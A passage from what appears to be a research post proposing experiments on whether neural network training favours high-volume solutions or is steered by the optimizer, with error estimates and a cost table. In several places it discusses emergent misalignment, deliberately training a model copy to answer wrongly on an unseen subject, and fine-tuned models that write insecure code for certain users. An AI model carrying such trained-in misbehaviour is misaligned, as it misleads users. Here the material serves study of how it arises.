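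where n is the number of weights. They say that in neural networks the variance of the curvatures is generally about as large as the squared mean. The typical error is then about 0.7n nats, or 22 million nats for Pythia 31M. Their rescaled estimator does better, but nobody knows by how much.

If a hundred runs split evenly between two kinds, we can estimate the logarithm of the ratio between them to within about 0.4 nats. For Pythia 31M, whose estimated log-volume is about −8 × 10⁸ nats, a volume measurement would have to be accurate to one part in two billion to match that precision. Some errors would cancel between models of the same design, but not necessarily this precisely.

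By the same arithmetic, an even split would be surprising if the volume account were right. If the log-volumes of two kinds differed by one part in a million, the gap would be about 800 nats, and one kind would never appear. Mixed outcomes are possible only if the two kinds have almost exactly the same total volume, perhaps because they differ in only a few directions. That is plausible for two grammatical rules in otherwise similar models, but it needs checking.

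### Comparisons that need less precision

One remedy is to work in a subspace small enough to sample by guess and check. An experimenter could pick 13 random directions through a pretrained model's weights and let fine-tuning change only the distances along them. The experimenter could then fine-tune from many random points in this subspace, and separately draw random points and keep those that reach the same training loss. If one draw in 10,000 reaches that loss, a million draws give about 100 accepted models to compare with 100 fine-tuned ones. Because the two sets are the same size, they have the same resolution, and no volume estimator is necessary. The random starting points also restore a source of variation that ordinary fine-tuning lacks.

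The proportions in one 13-dimensional slice may differ from those in the full space. Repeating the comparison in other random slices, and then with 20 or 40 directions, would show whether any agreement persists as the dimension grows. Restricting the measurement to one part of the model, as Ji and colleagues did, still leaves far too many dimensions for an accurate estimate. An attention head in Pythia-1B has 2.1 million weights, and the formula above gives a typical error of 1.5 million nats for a space of that size.

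Another remedy is to measure how the odds change when the data change. Suppose two kinds of solution are equally common, and researchers then add 1,000 training tokens that the first kind predicts better than the second by 0.002 nats each. A posterior sampler would then favour the first kind by 2 nats, or about 7 to 1. This prediction hardly depends on the volumes, which are almost the same before and after the addition. If training weighs loss less heavily than the posterior does, the shift in log odds will be smaller, but it should still be proportional to the total loss difference for every kind of added text. Under the optimizer account, there is no reason to expect this proportionality.

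The question-formation results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that the posterior might fail such a test. They varied the share of training sentences whose structure favours the English rule, and found both rules among their runs at shares of 10%, 90% and 100%. In a training set of ten million tokens, going from 10% to 90% would replace eight million tokens. If the new tokens favoured one rule by only 0.00001 nats each, the log odds would shift by 80 nats, and the other rule would vanish from the posterior samples. Either models that learn different rules fit both types of sentence almost equally well, or training does not weigh loss as a posterior sampler would. Comparing the losses of the two groups of models on each type of sentence could distinguish these explanations.

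Scherlis and Belrose also suggest computing volume by thermodynamic integration, which runs SGLD at a series of temperatures and adds up the average loss across them. They think this would be slower but more accurate than their estimator, and could serve as a standard for checking it. The method depends on SGLD staying in the right region.

The other idea is to use the training Jacobian to estimate the volume of starting weights that lead to a given behaviour. The training Jacobian is the matrix that describes how the final weights respond to small changes in the starting weights. This estimate would give the probability of outcomes too rare to appear in a hundred runs. But the same errors could arise, because this is also a volume in a space with millions or billions of dimensions.

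### Pairs of models with equal loss

Researchers can deliberately build a bad solution and measure the volume of the region around it, instead of counting outcomes. Scherlis and Belrose did this with a poisoned image network.

One could continue training two copies of a pretrained language model on the same text, while also training one of them to give wrong answers in a subject that the text never mentions. Training would stop when both copies have the same loss on the shared text. If the volume account is right, the copy trained to give wrong answers should have the smaller volume, because it generalizes badly. If the optimizer account is right, training could avoid bad solutions because the optimizer's path doesn't reach them, so either copy could have the smaller volume.

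The main confounder, as in the poisoning tests, is that the bad copy has more to learn. A third copy would help control for this. It could memorize an equal number of arbitrary but harmless facts, such as the phone numbers of invented people, until it reaches the same confidence. If the bad copy still has a smaller volume than the third copy, extra memorization is a less likely explanation.

Only the order of the volumes matters here, so large errors are tolerable if they affect all copies alike. If chance alone decided the order, the probability that the bad copy would have the smaller volume in all ten independent sets of three would be 1 in 1,024. A systematic error could still produce that result. Scherlis and Belrose worried that rescaling directions might favour one network over another, so they always reported the estimate without rescaling as well, and a language-model version should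 do the same. Even a clear result would compare only single neighbourhoods and leave the total volume of bad solutions unknown.

### Changing only the optimizer

Swapping the optimizer tests the volume account without measuring volume. Researchers could train models with AdamW and with Muon from the same distribution of starting weights, pick checkpoints with equal loss, and compare how often each behaviour appears. The frequencies should be the same if the volume account is right and differ if the optimizer matters. For example, the models trained with Muon might learn tasks without learning the structure the tasks share, as Muon-trained networks did in small experiments.

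Comparing optimizers requires several models from each, because two runs with the same optimizer also differ, as the Pythia seeds do. The difference between optimizers has to exceed this variation. If a behaviour appears in 10% of AdamW runs and 50% of Muon runs, detecting the difference takes about 20 runs of each. Detecting a difference between 10% and 20% takes about 200 of each.

The losses should match on each type of text, because two models can have the same average loss while one is better at code and the other at prose. Weight decay is a more serious confounder, because it acts like a prior and its best setting usually differs between optimizers. If the settings differ, the two optimizers should follow different volumes. Running both without weight decay would remove this problem, but the models would perform somewhat worse.

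Zhang and colleagues came close to this design when they varied the learning-rate schedule in their study of emergent misalignment. They compared pairs of runs in which the better-aligned model also had the lower training loss, and recorded the largest difference in alignment score. This difference shrank roughly as a power law as they collected more answers, as it would if most of it were noise. The volume account predicts this result, but the optimizer account could also explain it, because the runs differed only in their schedules.

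### Sampling onward from a trained model

Researchers could also run SGLD from a trained model, which would sample the posterior if it ran long enough. If training already ends at typical points of the posterior, further sampling should change individual answers but not push behaviour in any consistent direction. If the optimizer tends to find atypical solutions, the model should drift towards behaviour that fills more of the volume. One sign of this drift would be a steady rise in the effective rank of the weight matrices, the property that distinguished the two networks in *The Grokked Illusion*.

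The sampler is the confounder. The chains that Ji and colleagues ran on Pythia-1B either left the region where predictions stay the same or hardly responded to the loss. Drift might therefore reflect damage to the model, and a lack of drift might mean that the chain had barely moved.

The loss gives a rough check on whether sampling has damaged the model. At the posterior's temperature, sampling raises the average loss above its minimum by λ/n nats per token, where n is now the number of training tokens. λ is at most half the number of weights. For Pythia-1B, which was trained on about 300 billion tokens, the rise should therefore be at most about 0.0017 nats per token, so a chain whose loss rises by 0.1 nats is not sampling the posterior.

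Researchers can check for a stuck chain by starting one chain from each of two models that behave differently at equal loss, such as two that learned different grammatical rules. There is good evidence that the chains have explored the space only if both end with the same mix of behaviours. Because pretraining rarely stops at a minimum, some drift may come from further learning. Continuing ordinary training of a third model on the same number of tokens would show how much.

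Drift would count most clearly against the strong claim that training samples the posterior. The weaker claim concerns only which region the optimizer ends up in, so it allows the optimizer to settle at an unusual point within that region. Testing the weaker claim would require the chains to cross between regions, which could take far longer than any feasible run.

### Random perturbations with the same training score

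Guess and check is feasible near a pretrained model when the target improvement is small. Researchers could fine-tune a pretrained model on a narrow task many times, stopping each run at the same modest score. They could also apply thousands of random perturbations to the same pretrained weights and keep the models that reach that score. The volume account predicts that both groups will behave alike on unrelated tasks. If the optimizer matters, the fine-tuned models might share side effects, such as broad misalignment, that the perturbed models lack.

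The target score has to be modest because random perturbations rarely match a fully fine-tuned model. If one in a hundred reaches it, 5,000 draws leave 50 models to compare. Many of these will have been lucky on the examples used to select them, so one needs to score them again on new examples and match the groups on the second score.

The main confounder is that noise in the weights can act mostly as noise in the output, so the comparison needs the output-only perturbations of Dufour and colleagues as a control. If models selected from these perturbations behave like the models with perturbed weights, the comparison provides little evidence about the volume of parameter space. The best behaviours to compare are those that depend on context, such as writing insecure code only for certain users, because a fixed preference for some words over others is unlikely to produce them.

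The groups should also match on more than accuracy. In one of Dufour and colleagues' comparisons on the chemistry task, perturbing the outputs gave higher accuracy than perturbing the weights because it chose the most common answer more often. When every answer category counted equally, perturbing the outputs scored 26.7% and perturbing the weights scored 29.7%.

### Cost and access

The table gives rough costs for a model with 7 billion weights and one with 200 billion, assuming all the weights are active for every token. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, and running a model takes two. The estimates assume that each processor costs $2 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or a tenth of that when generating text. Real costs could easily be several times higher.

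| Experiment | Scale | 7 billion weights | 200 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated fine-tuning | 1,000 runs, 3 million tokens each | $200 | $5,000 |
| Repeated pretraining | 100 runs, on 210 billion tokens (smaller model) or 10 trillion (larger) | $1.2 million | $1.7 billion |
| Equal-loss groups | 30 models, 1 billion tokens each | $1,800 | $50,000 |
| Optimizer swap in fine-tuning | 400 runs, 3 million tokens each | $70 | $2,000 |
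| Optimizer swap in pretraining | 40 runs, with the same data as repeated pretraining | $490,000 | $670 million |
| SGLD from a checkpoint | 20 chains, 10 billion tokens each | $12,000 | $330,000 |
| Random perturbations | 5,000 models, 200 problems each | $100 | $3,000 |

Measuring local volume adds little computation. Sampling 100 directions, with 30 steps to find the basin's edge in each, would take about nine processor-hours for the larger model, using the same 10,926 test tokens as Scherlis and Belrose.

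Outside researchers can do the fine-tuning and perturbation experiments on large open models. Schreiber and Goldstein have fine-tuned a model with 671 billion weights. For closed models, a fine-tuning service would let outsiders count behaviours across repeated runs, but they would need the developer's help to perturb the weights, change the optimizer or measure a volume. Running SGLD on the pretraining loss requires the pretraining text as well as the weights. That text is public for Pythia, but many developers release weights without the data.

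Only a large laboratory could repeat pretraining at the largest scale, and even it is unlikely to pay for a hundred full runs. It could instead save a checkpoint 99% of the way through a planned run and finish the last 1% a hundred times with different data orders, which would take about as much compute as one more full run. The resulting models would show only the variation that arises late in training. Resetting the last layers to random weights at the checkpoint, as Zhao and colleagues did with Qwen2.5, would add some of the variation that normally comes from the start of training.
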